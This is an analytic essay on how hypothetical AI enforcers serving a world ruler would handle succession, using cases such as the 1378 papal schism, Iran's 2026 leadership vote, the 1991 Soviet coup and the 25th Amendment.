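If AI enforcers obeyed a registered heir only after the ruler's verified death, no rebellion could succeed while the ruler lived (*S* = 0 in Zhou's terms), and the succession would be certain (*w* = 1). The ruler could then safely name an heir early and let the heir learn to govern.

In Zhou's model, chance determines when the ruler dies, but a real heir could try poison, a corrupt doctor or convincing false evidence. Molotov claimed that Beria had hinted that he murdered Stalin, saying "I did him in!" Molotov thought Beria was trying to please him, and the boast is poor evidence of murder. An heir with AI enforcers would have a stronger motive than Beria did, because Beria still faced rivals after Stalin's death, while the heir would gain full power at once.

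The heir would also have a reason to hurry. Li and colleagues argue that dictators name successors only when they can remove them, and find support in data on 169 long-serving dictators. A ruler with AI enforcers could always remove an heir by changing one name. Suppose the ruler has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year and a 5 per cent chance of choosing somebody else. The heir's chance of ever ruling is then about 2 in 7, or 29 per cent. Doubling the ruler's risk of death would raise the heir's chance to 4 in 9, or 44 per cent.

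Making the choice permanent would remove the heir's reason to hurry, but the ruler would be stuck with an heir who turned out badly. A notice period before a dismissal took effect would be worse than either a permanent or a revocable choice, because the dismissed heir would have a reason to kill the ruler before the period ended.

### Who certifies that the ruler is dead

A person or an instrument has to notify the enforcers when the ruler dies. A false report would take command from a living ruler, and a missed death would leave a dead ruler's orders in force. Suppose there are five certifiers, each with a 10 per cent chance of giving in to a plotter who wants a false certificate and a 10 per cent chance of failing to confirm a real death.

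| Certifiers who must agree | Chance that a plot against a living ruler works | Chance that the enforcers miss a real death |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The calculation that makes three of five look like a good compromise assumes that the certifiers decide independently. A named heir could offer all five the same reward or make the same threat, and they would know that the heir might soon have absolute power over them. The certifiers would also have to survive the current ruler's suspicions. In his last months Stalin imprisoned his own physician as part of the Doctors' Plot, a fabricated case against doctors he accused of murdering Soviet leaders.

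Before accepting a certificate, the enforcers could ask the ruler to respond and wait two days for an answer. This would defeat a forged certificate unless the plotters could also keep the ruler from answering. But if the office really were vacant, there would be no commander for those two days, and Malenkov told the meeting of 5 March 1953 that the country could not bear even an hour's interruption.

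Incapacity is harder to certify than death, because it comes in degrees and may end. Stalin lay helpless for days before he died, but another ruler might recover and demand control of the enforcers back. The 25th Amendment to the US constitution sets out a procedure for this kind of dispute. Somebody would have to give orders in the meantime. If the heir did so, he or she would command the enforcers while the ruler was still alive, which this design is meant to prevent. The enforcers could restrict an acting ruler as they would a regent, by refusing any order that affected the incapacitated ruler's treatment, the certifiers or the choice of heir.

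### Secret and disputed nominations

An heir who does not know they have been chosen has less reason to kill the ruler. From the 1720s, China's Qing emperors wrote the heir's name in secret, put it in a sealed box behind a plaque in the palace, and kept a second copy elsewhere for comparison. Because courtiers did not know which prince had been chosen, they could not single him out for flattery or murder. AI enforcers could keep such a name secret indefinitely and let the ruler change it every week.

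The heir might then come to power unprepared. If the enforcers announced an unexpected name, people would have to trust that the ruler had entered it. The Qing could check the name by comparing two papers in the emperor's handwriting, but a change to a stored file might leave no visible trace, so the people with access to it could choose the next ruler. Separate copies would help if different people kept them and no one could alter them all.

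A nomination can also be genuine but ambiguous. Hua's supporters relied heavily on a note in which Mao told him, "With you in charge, I am at ease." Historians disagree about whether Mao meant the succession or some routine business that Hua had just reported to him. Enforcers interpreting the note could have reached either conclusion. Requiring a fixed form of words or recognizing only registered nominations would avoid this ambiguity.

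Even then, the latest nomination would normally replace earlier ones, so anyone who controlled access to a dying ruler could press them, while confused, to register a new heir. Ignoring changes made in, for example, the ruler's final month would prevent most of this abuse, but it would also exclude any honest change of mind. The enforcers could identify that month only after the ruler died, so nobody could be sure that a new nomination was valid until the ruler had lived for a month after making it.

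### Whether orderly succession is dangerous

Bryan Caplan thinks an unsolved succession problem has been good for humanity. In Econlib's extracts from *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao. If totalitarian regimes soften because new leaders believe in the ideology less than their predecessors did, a reliable way of replacing one believer with another could make such a regime last. Caplan also warns, on Econlib (2008), that people who turn to world government as protection against other catastrophes could make a worse one more likely.

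Marginal Revolution's *Are autocratic successors less fierce?* (2005) lists tyrants' fear of fierce subordinates as a possible reason their successors are milder. AI enforcers would remove that fear, because ruthlessness would be no use against the ruler without command of the enforcers. The ruler could then choose the most ruthless candidate available.

Beria is an awkward case for any theory about mild heirs. He was one of the men most responsible for Stalin's terror, yet eight days after Stalin's death he ordered a review of the Doctors' Plot, and in April he banned torture. Torigian thinks Beria was trying to win support, and that the other leaders mostly agreed with the reforms. They had all lived in fear of Stalin, and none was strong enough to rule without allies. An heir with AI enforcers might also remember living in fear, but would need no allies and so would have one less reason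 to reform.

Choosing a like-minded heir is also difficult. Francisco Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, and the prince promised to keep the regime. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos quickly led Spain to democracy. An heir whom the ruler can easily dismiss has good reason to hide such plans. Constant surveillance would make hiding them harder, but it could not reveal opinions that the heir formed only after taking power.

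Small risks would also accumulate. If rulers reigned for 48 years each, a thousand years would contain about 21 successions. If each succession had a 90 per cent chance of producing a ruler who kept the founder's policies, the chance that all 21 did so would be 11 per cent. Raising that to 50 per cent would require a chance of about 97 per cent at each succession.

A founder could avoid relying on the heirs' beliefs by giving the AI enforcers standing orders that no successor could cancel. With such enforcers, Mao could have named Lin Biao as his heir and Zhang Chunqiao as Lin's, and they would have rejected any attempt by Lin to substitute his own son. Human institutions rarely hold a new ruler to such a plan. Saudi Arabia created the post of deputy crown prince so that each new king would take the throne with an heir already in place. Salman became king in January 2015, removed the heir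 he had inherited that April, and replaced the next one with his own son in 2017.

With standing orders of this kind, the danger Caplan describes would no longer depend on finding believers. A reformer could inherit the office and still be unable to stop the arrests. But the founder would have to foresee what later rulers might need to do. A determined successor could work around narrow orders, while broad ones could stop a successor from dealing with a new disease or a famine. The founder could also use standing orders to restrain a later tyrant like Stalin, by forbidding the enforcers to carry out a purge or to obey one person for more than ten years.

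## Elected successors: the papal schism of 1378 and Iran in 2026

If electors choose the next ruler only after the old one has gone, there is no named heir with a reason to kill the ruler. The electors become the target of pressure instead. In Rome in 1378, cardinals elected a pope while a hostile crowd waited outside, then said the crowd had forced them and elected another. In Iran in March 2026, senior clerics voted twice within a week for the same supreme leader, while the Revolutionary Guards, the country's most powerful armed force, pressed them to choose him.

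### Two thirds of the votes and a locked door

Early papal elections gave weight to the "sounder" part of the electors as well as the larger part, so a minority could always claim to be the sounder part. Rival groups of cardinals each enthroned a pope in 1130 and again in 1159. Alexander III spent almost twenty years fighting rivals who arose from the 1159 dispute, and in 1179 he had a church council require the votes of two thirds of the cardinals. The council explained in its decree why Rome needed a stricter rule than other churches did. Elsewhere a superior could settle a disputed election, but the pope had no superior, and the head of a world government would have none either.

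A high threshold makes deadlock more likely. After Clement IV died at Viterbo in November 1268, the cardinals failed to agree for 33 months. The townspeople locked them in a palace, reduced their food and, according to tradition, took off the roof. Three cardinals died. The rest left the choice to a committee of six, which picked an archdeacon who was away on crusade. He became Gregory X, and in 1274 he made it a rule that the cardinals had to live together in one closed room, or conclave, until they chose a pope. After three days they got one dish at each meal, and after five more days, only bread, water and wine. His successors suspended the rule two years later, and Celestine V restored it in 1294 after another vacancy, of 27 months.

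AI enforcers could guard a conclave without taking bribes or pitying the cardinals, but they could not make the cardinals agree. If the threshold for election falls over time, a bare majority can refuse to compromise and wait. In 1996 John Paul II allowed the cardinals to elect a pope by a simple majority after about thirty failed ballots, which created this problem. In 2007 Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds rule for every ballot.

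### Two popes from the same cardinals

For most of the fourteenth century the popes lived at Avignon, in what is now southern France. Gregory XI moved back to Rome and died there on 27 March 1378. Sixteen cardinals, eleven of them French, went into conclave on 7 April while a crowd shouted for a Roman pope, or at least an Italian. The next day the cardinals chose Bartolomeo Prignano, the archbishop of Bari, who was Italian but not Roman. The crowd broke in before they could announce their choice. The cardinals dressed an elderly Roman colleague as pope to calm the intruders, and fled.

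Prignano became Urban VI. For several weeks the cardinals treated him as pope. They attended his coronation, asked him for favours and wrote to their colleagues in Avignon that they had elected him freely. Urban berated them in public for their luxury. During the summer the French cardinals left for Anagni, south-east of Rome, where Breton mercenaries protected them. On 9 August they declared the April election void, saying they had voted in fear of their lives. On 20 September, with the Italians abstaining, most of the April electors chose Robert of Geneva, who became Clement VII and later settled in Avignon.

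The two-thirds rule worked as intended in both elections. It prevents two men from winning the same ballot, since sixteen cardinals cannot give eleven votes to each, but it does not prevent the same eleven cardinals from voting for one man in April and another in September.

It was hard to establish whether the crowd had forced the first vote. The cardinals' flight shows that they were afraid, and some had good reason to think that choosing a Frenchman would get them killed. But some of them had discussed Prignano before the conclave, and the crowd had first demanded a Roman, which he was not. They also continued to acknowledge him after the danger had passed, and turned against him only after he had given them another motive. The king of Castile had witnesses questioned, held an inquiry at Medina del Campo in 1380 and 1381, and then declared for Clement. By then most witnesses had taken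 a side. The Catholic Church now counts Urban and his successors as the true popes, but historians still disagree about how free the April vote was.

Other rulers mostly followed their alliances. France and Scotland supported Clement, and England supported Urban. Each pope appointed cardinals, who elected a successor when he died, so the schism outlived both men. Candidates on both sides swore to resign for the sake of unity if elected, but the winners made excuses for staying in office.

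In 1409 cardinals from the two camps met at Pisa, deposed both popes and elected a third. Neither deposed pope accepted the decision, and each still had the support of some rulers, so the Church now had three popes. The Council of Constance, which met from 1414, succeeded because Sigismund, the German king, backed it with force and diplomacy. When John XXIII, the pope of the Pisan line, fled the council, Sigismund made John's protector surrender, and John was brought back as a prisoner. Gregory XII, of the Roman line, resigned after the council let him formally summon it. Benedict XIII, of the Avignon line, refused to resign, so Sigismund persuaded the Spanish kingdoms to abandon him. In November 1417 the cardinals and thirty deputies from five nations elected Martin V under a rule that required the votes of two thirds of the cardinals and two thirds of each nation's deputies.

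Gregory's summons would matter a great deal to AI enforcers using office authorization. John had convened the council and Gregory had convened it again, so enforcers that recognized either man could have traced the council's authority back to their own pope. Enforcers that recognized Benedict could not, and would have gone on obeying him. Benedict held out in a castle on the Spanish coast until he died in 1423, and did little harm because hardly anyone still followed his orders.

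### Whether electors may take back a vote

A month before electing Martin, the council dealt with the question that had started the schism. It decreed that an election was void if the electors acted under fear serious enough to move a steadfast person, and that their later consent could not make it valid. The electors had to get to safety as soon as they could and declare the fear before notaries and witnesses. But they could not elect anyone else until a general council had judged the case, unless the man they had elected died or resigned.

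So the electors could make an accusation, but somebody else had to judge it. Enforcers would need a similar rule, because every simpler one fails. If the first certified vote is final, anyone who can frighten the electors for a day can choose the ruler permanently. If the same majority can vote again whenever it likes, it can remove the ruler at any time, and so can anyone who frightens the electors into doing it. If the electors can change their vote only within a set period, anyone threatening them knows to continue until that period ends.

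The council's rule also assumes that electors can get to safety. The cardinals could speak freely at Anagni because Urban's men could not reach them there. Under a world government, electors would have nowhere to go beyond the reach of the winner's enforcers. An elector who stays silent may be content or terrified, and the enforcers would have to tell which. Constant surveillance would help if the new ruler could not delete the recordings. Records of calls and visits to electors would be better evidence than the testimony at Medina del Campo.

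### Iran's rules for choosing a leader

Iran's supreme leader serves for life and commands the armed forces. Ali Khamenei had held the post for almost 37 years when American and Israeli air strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. *Leadership in the Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, from the Office of the Supreme Leader, gives the procedure for replacing him. Article 107 assigns the choice to "experts elected by the people". Article 111 requires them to choose in the shortest possible time and also lets them dismiss a leader who is incapable or unqualified. Neither article specifies what majority they need, and Article 108 lets the experts set their own procedure.

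These experts are the 88 clerics of the Assembly of Experts, who serve eight-year terms. *Inside Iran's succession process* (Gambrell, 2026) explains that candidates for the assembly need the approval of the Guardian Council, Iran's constitutional watchdog. The supreme leader appoints the council's clerical members, who do this vetting, so he indirectly controls who can choose his successor.

Khamenei's vetters disqualified 366 of the 510 candidates for the assembly election of March 2024, leaving 144 to compete for 88 seats, according to *Moving to a post-Khamenei era* (Abdi, 2024). They excluded Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had sat in the assembly for about 24 years. In one single-seat province, they rejected all four rivals of the sitting president, Ebrahim Raisi, and an unknown cleric then agreed to run so that there would be some competition. Abdi expected the resulting assembly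 to be a rubber stamp.

Until the Assembly of Experts chose a new leader, a council of three took over the leader's duties. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran president says new leadership council 'has begun its work'* names them as President Masoud Pezeshkian, the head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, and a senior cleric, Alireza Arafi. Under Article 111 of the constitution, they could declare war or peace, or replace the commander of the Guards, only with the approval of three quarters of the Expediency Council, an advisory body that Khamenei had appointed.

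Their control of the forces was doubtful from the first day. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about an attack on Oman, which had been mediating for Iran. He described the units as "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were following general instructions given in advance. Araghchi had an obvious interest in disowning the attack, but if his account was accurate, human soldiers were still carrying out a dead ruler's orders.

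On 7 March, Pezeshkian apologized to the Gulf states and announced that attacks on them would stop. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards*, that the Guards were furious and he had to back down. One of their sources thought the Guards were now running the country. Fassihi (2026), writing for the New York Times in *Intrigue, Power Plays and Rivalries*, instead calls Ali Larijani, the head of the national security council, the country's de facto ruler. Neither the Guards nor Larijani had that role under the constitution.

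### How the assembly chose Mojtaba Khamenei

Fassihi interviewed anonymous officials, clerics and Guards members. In this account, the assembly held a virtual meeting on 3 March, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba won the two-thirds majority he needed. State media prepared to announce the result at dawn. Larijani stopped the announcement, saying it would expose the new leader to assassination. Opponents used the delay to attack the result, arguing that the constitution required members to vote in person. Two of the dead leader's closest aides testified that he had not wanted any relative to succeed him, and produced a written will to that effect. Mojtaba Khamenei had also reportedly declined the post, though a politician close to him called this a customary show of modesty.

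The Guards' generals then demanded an immediate final vote, and their former intelligence chief telephoned all 88 members of the assembly. The assembly met again on 8 March. It decided that the will did not bind it and that wartime rules allowed a virtual vote, and then elected the same man.

Other outlets described more coercive methods. Iran International's *Guards push fast Mojtaba Khamenei announcement amid dissent over hereditary rule* (2026) reported that commanders visited and called members until minutes before the first vote, that the assembly's leadership board cut the debate short, and that at least eight members planned to boycott the next session. IranWire's *IRGC Threatened Some "Experts" to Secure Mojtaba Khamenei's Leadership* (2026) alleged threats against members' families. Both outlets oppose the government and relied on unnamed sources, but Hafezi and McDowall, whose five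 sources included senior Iranians, also heard that the Guards had threatened critics.

NIAC's *New details emerge about Mojtaba* summarizes a different account that Mohsen Heidari, a member of the assembly, has given in public. The accounts conflict on points that enforcers would need to know.

| Question | Anonymous sources | Heidari |
|---|---|---|
| How did members vote on 8 March? | Remotely, on sealed ballots that couriers collected (Fassihi) | At a meeting place, after travelling there under guard (NIAC) |
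| How many supported the winner? | 59 of 88 (Fassihi) | 85 to 90 per cent of those present (Hafezi and McDowall) |
| Was he a candidate from the start? | Yes, and he won the first vote on 3 March (Fassihi) | No, members objected that his name was missing from the list (NIAC) |
| Did outsiders press the electors? | Yes, the Guards did (Hafezi and McDowall) | No, there was no campaigning or manoeuvring (NIAC) |

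The count is the most awkward of these. Heidari also acknowledged that some members never heard about the meeting, and Iran International calculated from his figures that about 59 attended and 50 or more voted for the winner. Fifty votes would satisfy a rule requiring two thirds of those present, but would fall nine short of two thirds of the whole assembly. NE Herald's *Iran appoints Mojtaba Khamenei as new supreme leader amid Middle East tension* (2026) reproduces the official announcement, which mentions only a "decisive vote".

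Each side accused the other of interfering. One member of the assembly compared the attempt to reopen the first vote to a coup by "hands from outside the assembly". The only earlier succession, after Ruhollah Khomeini died in 1989, had depended heavily on the word of the politician Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who told the assembly that the dying Khomeini had whispered Ali Khamenei's name. The constitution at the time required a more senior religious scholar than Khamenei, so the assembly elected him provisionally in June, then elected him again in August after a referendum had changed the requirement.

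Human soldiers settled the 2026 dispute. The Guards pledged full obedience to the new leader within hours, according to Bloomberg's *Khamenei's Son Takes Power in Iran as Trump Downplays Oil Spike* (2026), and people who had tried to stop him congratulated him.

### Replaying the two elections

With AI enforcers, the schism would probably never have started. Urban would have commanded them from his coronation at the latest, under almost any kind of authorization, and could have stopped the cardinals on the road to Anagni. Christians would have avoided 39 years of rival popes, but they would have had no way to remove Urban. In 1385 he discovered that six of his cardinals had asked a lawyer whether guardians could govern in place of an unfit pope. He had the cardinals tortured, and five died in his custody.

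Quorum authorization is the exception, because if every order had needed approval from two thirds of the cardinals, Urban would have lost command when they turned against him in August. But he named more than twenty new cardinals on 18 September, two days before the old ones elected Clement. Those appointments were valid only if Urban was still pope, and if they were valid, the old cardinals no longer had two thirds. The enforcers would have had to decide whether he was still pope before they could count the votes.

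Under a world government, the Iranian case would have to begin differently, because there would be no foreign state to bomb the ruler. If an explosion with another cause killed Khamenei and scattered the assembly, the Guards could not cite the war, which was their main argument for haste. According to Fassihi, Mojtaba Khamenei most likely would not have succeeded his father if his father had died naturally, so another candidate might have won.

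If the dispute had nevertheless gone the same way, enforcers using office authorization would have had two possible commanders between 3 and 8 March: the interim council and Mojtaba Khamenei, who had won an unannounced vote and had reportedly declined the post. Enforcers that took his refusal literally would have kept obeying the council, although a friend of his thought he was only being polite. Enforcers would also have had to decide whether an order to stop attacking somebody counted as a declaration of peace, which the interim council could not make alone. If it did not count, they would have obeyed Pezeshkian's order regardless of the generals' anger.

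The rule on repeat votes would have made the biggest difference.

| Rule | Rome, 1378 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The first certified vote is final | Urban rules until he dies in 1389 | Mojtaba Khamenei commands from 3 March, if he accepts |
| The same electors can vote again at any time | Clement takes command in September | The new leader has to keep the assembly's support, or keep it afraid |
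| The electors have 30 days to annul | Urban stays, because the cardinals waited four months | Opponents have until early April, and the Guards have to keep up the pressure until then |
| A separate body judges any claim of coercion | Nobody rules until a council meets, unless someone governs meanwhile | The obvious judge is the Guardian Council, which owes its seats directly or indirectly to the dead leader |

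Credential authorization would have favoured Mojtaba Khamenei, who had run his father's office for years and might have known where to find a code. Personal authorization would have worked against him, because his father had reportedly given advisers three names that did not include his. The enforcers still could not have determined whom to obey from that list, since the names were in no order.

He might also have failed the enforcers' test after winning. The strikes that killed his father also badly wounded him. *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported in August that Iranians had still not seen or heard him. Enforcers that identified a ruler by face and voice might not have recognized him. If they had accepted written orders instead, the people who delivered his messages could have forged them.

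Iranians have faced much the same problem. According to Kommersant's *Власти Ирана объяснили, почему Хаменеи не появляется на публике* (2026), Araghchi admitted in early December that he had not yet met the leader, but insisted that the leader received reports and gave instructions. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026) that the commander of the Guards had probably taken at least temporary control of military decisions and of the negotiations. By December, Azizi wrote in *Tehran Games* (2026) that the leader was consolidating power through men he had chosen. Article 111 gives the interim council a leader's duties while he is temporarily unable to perform them, but it does not specify who decides that he is unable.

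### Rulers who would lose the vote

A ruler who commands the enforcers can influence the electors in three ways. The crudest is to pressure them, which the Guards did mostly by telephone. Replacing them takes longer but attracts less attention, and the vetting of 2024 shows how far it can go. But it is not completely reliable. If the will was genuine, an assembly that Khamenei had spent years shaping chose the son he had ruled out, because the Guards could still press their case after he died.

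The third way is to keep the electors from meeting. If 59 of 88 members must be present, a ruler who fears dismissal can prevent a valid vote by detaining 30 of them, closing a few roads or stopping some invitations from arriving. Some members of the assembly missed the vote of 8 March. According to Heidari, they were in the city of Qom at the time but had not heard about it.

If the electors met anyway and voted the ruler out, only the enforcers in a world government could carry out the vote, and they would have to act against the person they had been obeying. Sigismund could arrest a pope in the fifteenth century because his soldiers did not answer to the pope. The enforcers would have to receive each elector's vote directly, since an incumbent could intercept a certificate. They would also have to refuse, from the start, any order to detain electors, cut their communications or change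 the rules for counting their votes.

Such enforcers could remove a tyrant within hours, but they could also remove a good ruler whose enemies had coerced 59 clerics by kidnapping their families. Protecting the electors against everyone, not only the ruler, would reduce this danger. But then nobody could arrest an elector who had taken a bribe unless a court could authorize it, and the ruler would try to control the court.

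A vacancy raises the same difficulty, because whoever commands the enforcers during it can pressure the electors. Arafi sat on Iran's interim council while the moderates were proposing him for leader. The rules could bar caretakers from being elected to the post they are filling, and the enforcers could refuse any order from them that concerns the election.

### Fixed terms and election for life

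A ruler elected for life stays in power if the electors cannot meet, cannot agree or are too frightened to vote, and so benefits from obstructing them. With a fixed term, the ruler loses command on a known date whether or not there is a successor, much as American nuclear authority passes at noon on inauguration day. Detaining 30 electors would then produce a vacancy, which is bad for everyone but does not keep the incumbent in office. Nobody has to prove that the ruler is dead, mad or unpopular. The enforcers need only a clock that the ruler cannot reset and a rule against extending the term.

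Holding elections more often increases the risk that somebody will seize the process permanently. Suppose each election carries a 1 per cent risk of this. With six-year terms, there would be about 167 elections in a thousand years, and the chance of at least one permanent seizure would be 81 per cent. With 48-year reigns, there would be about 21 elections, and the chance would be 19 per cent.

But the risk per election is probably higher with life terms, because a ruler with 48 years in office has far longer to replace electors, vetters and judges than one with six. Life terms lose their advantage if a ruler for life is more than about eight times as likely to end free elections as a ruler with a six-year term. Ali Khamenei's assembly, elected after he had chosen the vetters for more than three decades, suggests that a factor of eight is plausible, but one country is not enough evidence to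 establish the number.

Electors who choose a ruler for life can limit the damage of a bad choice by picking somebody old. Cardinals have often done this, sometimes because no faction could win outright and each hoped to do better next time. This works only while rulers age. If medicine stopped ageing, the first election for life might also be the last for many centuries, and the electors would have strong reason to fight over it at least as hard as the Guards and their opponents did.

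## Command by code: nuclear weapons and shared keys

Nuclear forces use codes to check who is giving an order, which makes them the closest existing equivalent of AI enforcers that authorize commands by credential. But human officers still have to carry out the order. When plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from his nuclear terminal in August 1991, the outcome depended more on the officers than on the codes.

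### Noon on inauguration day

To order a nuclear strike, an American president would call the Pentagon's command centre and read out a code from a card known as the biscuit. The code confirms that the caller is the president (Gronlund, 2018). The command centre then sends a separate encrypted order to the pilots and missile crews. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president. But it also quotes a former commander of the nuclear forces, who said that soldiers must follow orders only if they are legal and come from "competent authority". A correct code does not prove that an order meets either condition.

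When a president leaves office, one person can hold a launch code while another has the authority to order a launch. The old term ends at noon on 20 January. Normally both presidents attend the ceremony, and a military aide hands the "football", a briefcase with the launch procedures and communications equipment, to a colleague. In 2021 Donald Trump refused to attend Joe Biden's inauguration and flew to Florida about three hours beforehand with a football and his "biscuit", the card that carries the president's codes. It was the first handover at which a second football was active, according to Space War's *Delicate dance handing off the US nuclear football*. There are at least three or four identical footballs, according to the nuclear weapons specialist Stephen Schwartz in The War Zone's *The Nuclear Football Is Now Following President Joe Biden Around*. He expected the aide in Florida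 to leave Trump's side at noon.

Accounts differ slightly on whether the codes themselves expire. A New York Times report in NZ Herald said Trump's codes would stop working at noon, like a cancelled credit card. The journalist Garrett Graff told Coffee or Die Magazine that the president's authority expires rather than the codes, so reading out the correct code after noon would achieve nothing. Human officers could ignore the difference because they all knew who had taken the oath, but AI enforcers could not. If the codes stop working, enforcers can rely on the code alone, but somebody has to cancel the old one and activate the new one. If only the authority expires, enforcers have to know who holds the office.

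In either case, somebody had to prepare a biscuit for Biden before noon, and so had to know who would become president at noon. Congress had settled that question two weeks earlier, after a crowd attacked the Capitol to stop it from doing so. If a succession were unsettled, the officials who issue the codes would in practice choose the ruler.

### Gorbachev's missing terminal

The committee that tried to replace Gorbachev in August 1991 also had to deal with his nuclear terminal, a briefcase code-named Cheget. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates what the officers in charge of it told prosecutors. Nine of them had gone with Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, and three were on watch in a guesthouse a hundred metres from him. At 16:32 on 18 August, all their equipment went dead except a radio telephone. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told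 the watch commander that this was how it should be, that the outage would last 24 hours and that the president knew about it.

According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the system in Moscow, heard about the fault after 17:00 and went home as usual. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard about the new committee on the radio, and later suggested that he hadn't believed the explanation. A superior ordered him to bring the terminal back. That evening its guards flew it to Moscow in Gorbachev's plane, with its memory erased. Gorbachev had no working terminal until he returned to Moscow on 22 August.

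The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, also had terminals, and both supported the coup. Soviet succession rules required the military to activate a spare terminal for Vice-President Yanayev if Gorbachev died or lost office. There is no evidence that it did. Tsypkin thinks the commanders were reluctant to give the symbol of supreme power to a man who was drunk throughout the coup, and then face revenge from Gorbachev or Yeltsin. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any order from the plotters to the nuclear forces. A London Review of Books article quoted on Vukutu credits General Maksimov of the rocket forces.

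Nobody has established who could have launched a missile during those three days. Boldyrev testified that the system could not work without the president's terminal. The prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, concluded that the generals and the KGB had been in control throughout. Moiseev said that he had changed the codes and made all three terminals useless, but he had backed the losing side and had strong reason to claim that he had acted responsibly. The US senator Sam Nunn raised the matter with Gorbachev less than two weeks after the coup and "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021).

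The Moscow Times resolves some of the conflict by separating authorizing codes from enabling codes. An authorizing code shows that the right person has given the order, while an enabling code makes it physically possible to fire. The newspaper compares them to legal ownership and possession, and an analyst it quotes believed that the generals could enable most of the weapons without waiting for the president. Gorbachev's briefcase could only authorize their use. With AI enforcers the distinction would mostly disappear, because the machine that checks the ruler's code would also hold the weapon, leaving a general who distrusted the ruler with nothing to withhold.

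The Soviet General Staff helped to dismantle President Gorbachev's terminal because, Tsypkin argues, decades of fear had taught officers not to question the KGB. AI enforcers would have done better in this respect because they would not have been afraid, but they would still have lost contact with Gorbachev, since the KGB ran his telephone lines.

AI enforcers might have handled Yanayev's claim to power worse than the Soviet officers did. If they had believed the announcement that Gorbachev was ill, they could have given the vice-president a working terminal at once. The officers waited because they doubted Yanayev and his chances of success.

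### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. The four letters are identical, and each is kept in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) explains that a crew opens its letter only if it determines that Britain has suffered an attack and that no orders are coming. The crew first works through a series of checks, including listening for radio transmissions, according to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*. Officials destroy unopened letters when the next prime minister takes over.

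Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) suggests that the letters matter much less than their fame implies. They are still a rare case in which a government has deliberately arranged, within narrow limits, for soldiers to carry out a dead person's orders. A letter covers one situation and takes effect only when no living person is giving orders, and a successor can replace it on the first day in office. A dead world ruler's standing orders might have none of these limits.

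A world government could use such letters to cover a vacancy. A sealed letter might order the enforcers to protect the electors, keep the hospitals open and arrest nobody until there is a new ruler. The danger is that they might open it when the ruler is only cut off. A submarine crew treats silence as a sign that the government may be gone, but Gorbachev's house went silent in 1991 because somebody had cut a cable. If the letter also named an heir, the heir could try to bring it into force by isolating the ruler for long enough.

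AI enforcers could check more than the radio, since they would have cameras and sensors almost everywhere. It would be hard to convince them falsely that a city had been destroyed. The death of one person in a closed room leaves much less evidence, and the witnesses may be the people who want the letter opened.

A British letter of last resort also remains valid until somebody replaces it. A world ruler's letter would need an expiry date in case the AI enforcers never accepted a successor, but the enforcers would need other instructions to follow after that date.

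### Twenty-seven days with two presidents

Section 4 of the 25th Amendment to the US constitution, ratified in 1967, provides for a president who cannot do the job and will not step aside. Nobody has used it yet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024), its drafters deliberately left "inability" undefined and concentrated on who decides. That suits an AI system, which would only have to count declarations and votes and would not have to diagnose the president.

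Suppose a president has had a stroke and claims to have recovered, but the vice president disagrees. The table shows the slowest timetable the amendment allows, based on the Congressional Research Service's account of each step and Kalt and Pozen's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*.

| When | What happens | Who has the powers | What a machine would have to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, morning | The vice president and 8 of the 15 Cabinet members declare the president unable | The vice president, as acting president | Who counts as a Cabinet member, and whether the leaders of both houses have received the declaration |
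| Day 0, evening | The president declares that there is no inability | Still the vice president | That the president has to wait four days |
| Day 1 | The president announces the dismissal of the eight and names replacements | Still the vice president | That a president without powers cannot dismiss anyone |
| Day 4 | The vice president and a Cabinet majority repeat their declaration | Still the vice president | Which of the two Cabinets to count |
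| Day 6 | Congress assembles, if it was not in session | Still the vice president | Whether Congress was in session, because that determines the deadline |
| Day 27 | The deadline for Congress to decide | The vice president if two thirds of each house find the president unable, otherwise the president | Whether the two thirds are of those voting or of all members, and that no vote means the president wins |

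The four-day wait is the weakest point. Under the amendment, the president "shall resume the powers and duties of his office unless" the vice president and Cabinet object within four days. Kalt says this wording and the record of the debates make it clear that the vice president stays in charge during the wait. But he admits that several commentators have read it the other way, and that a defiant president would have every incentive to do the same.

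With AI enforcers, the reading their designers chose would decide the dispute. If the president regained command at once, the next day's dismissals would be valid, the new Cabinet would not object, and the four days would pass with the president still in power. On Kalt's reading, the dismissals would have no effect, the old Cabinet would object, and Congress would vote. Human officers would face the same ambiguity, but they could stall while lawyers argued, as Soviet commanders did over Yanayev. Both claimants would already have a football, since one normally follows the vice president.

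Smaller flaws would matter too. A typist left the "s" off "departments" in the amendment's second mention of the Cabinet, which Justia's *Twenty-Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution* reproduces as "the executive department". Congress noticed the error but let it stand because everybody would know what it meant. A strictly literal machine might look for a single department. It is also unclear whether acting Cabinet members count. A 1965 House committee report would have let them take part, but Pozen finds that the amendment's supporters never reached a consensus.

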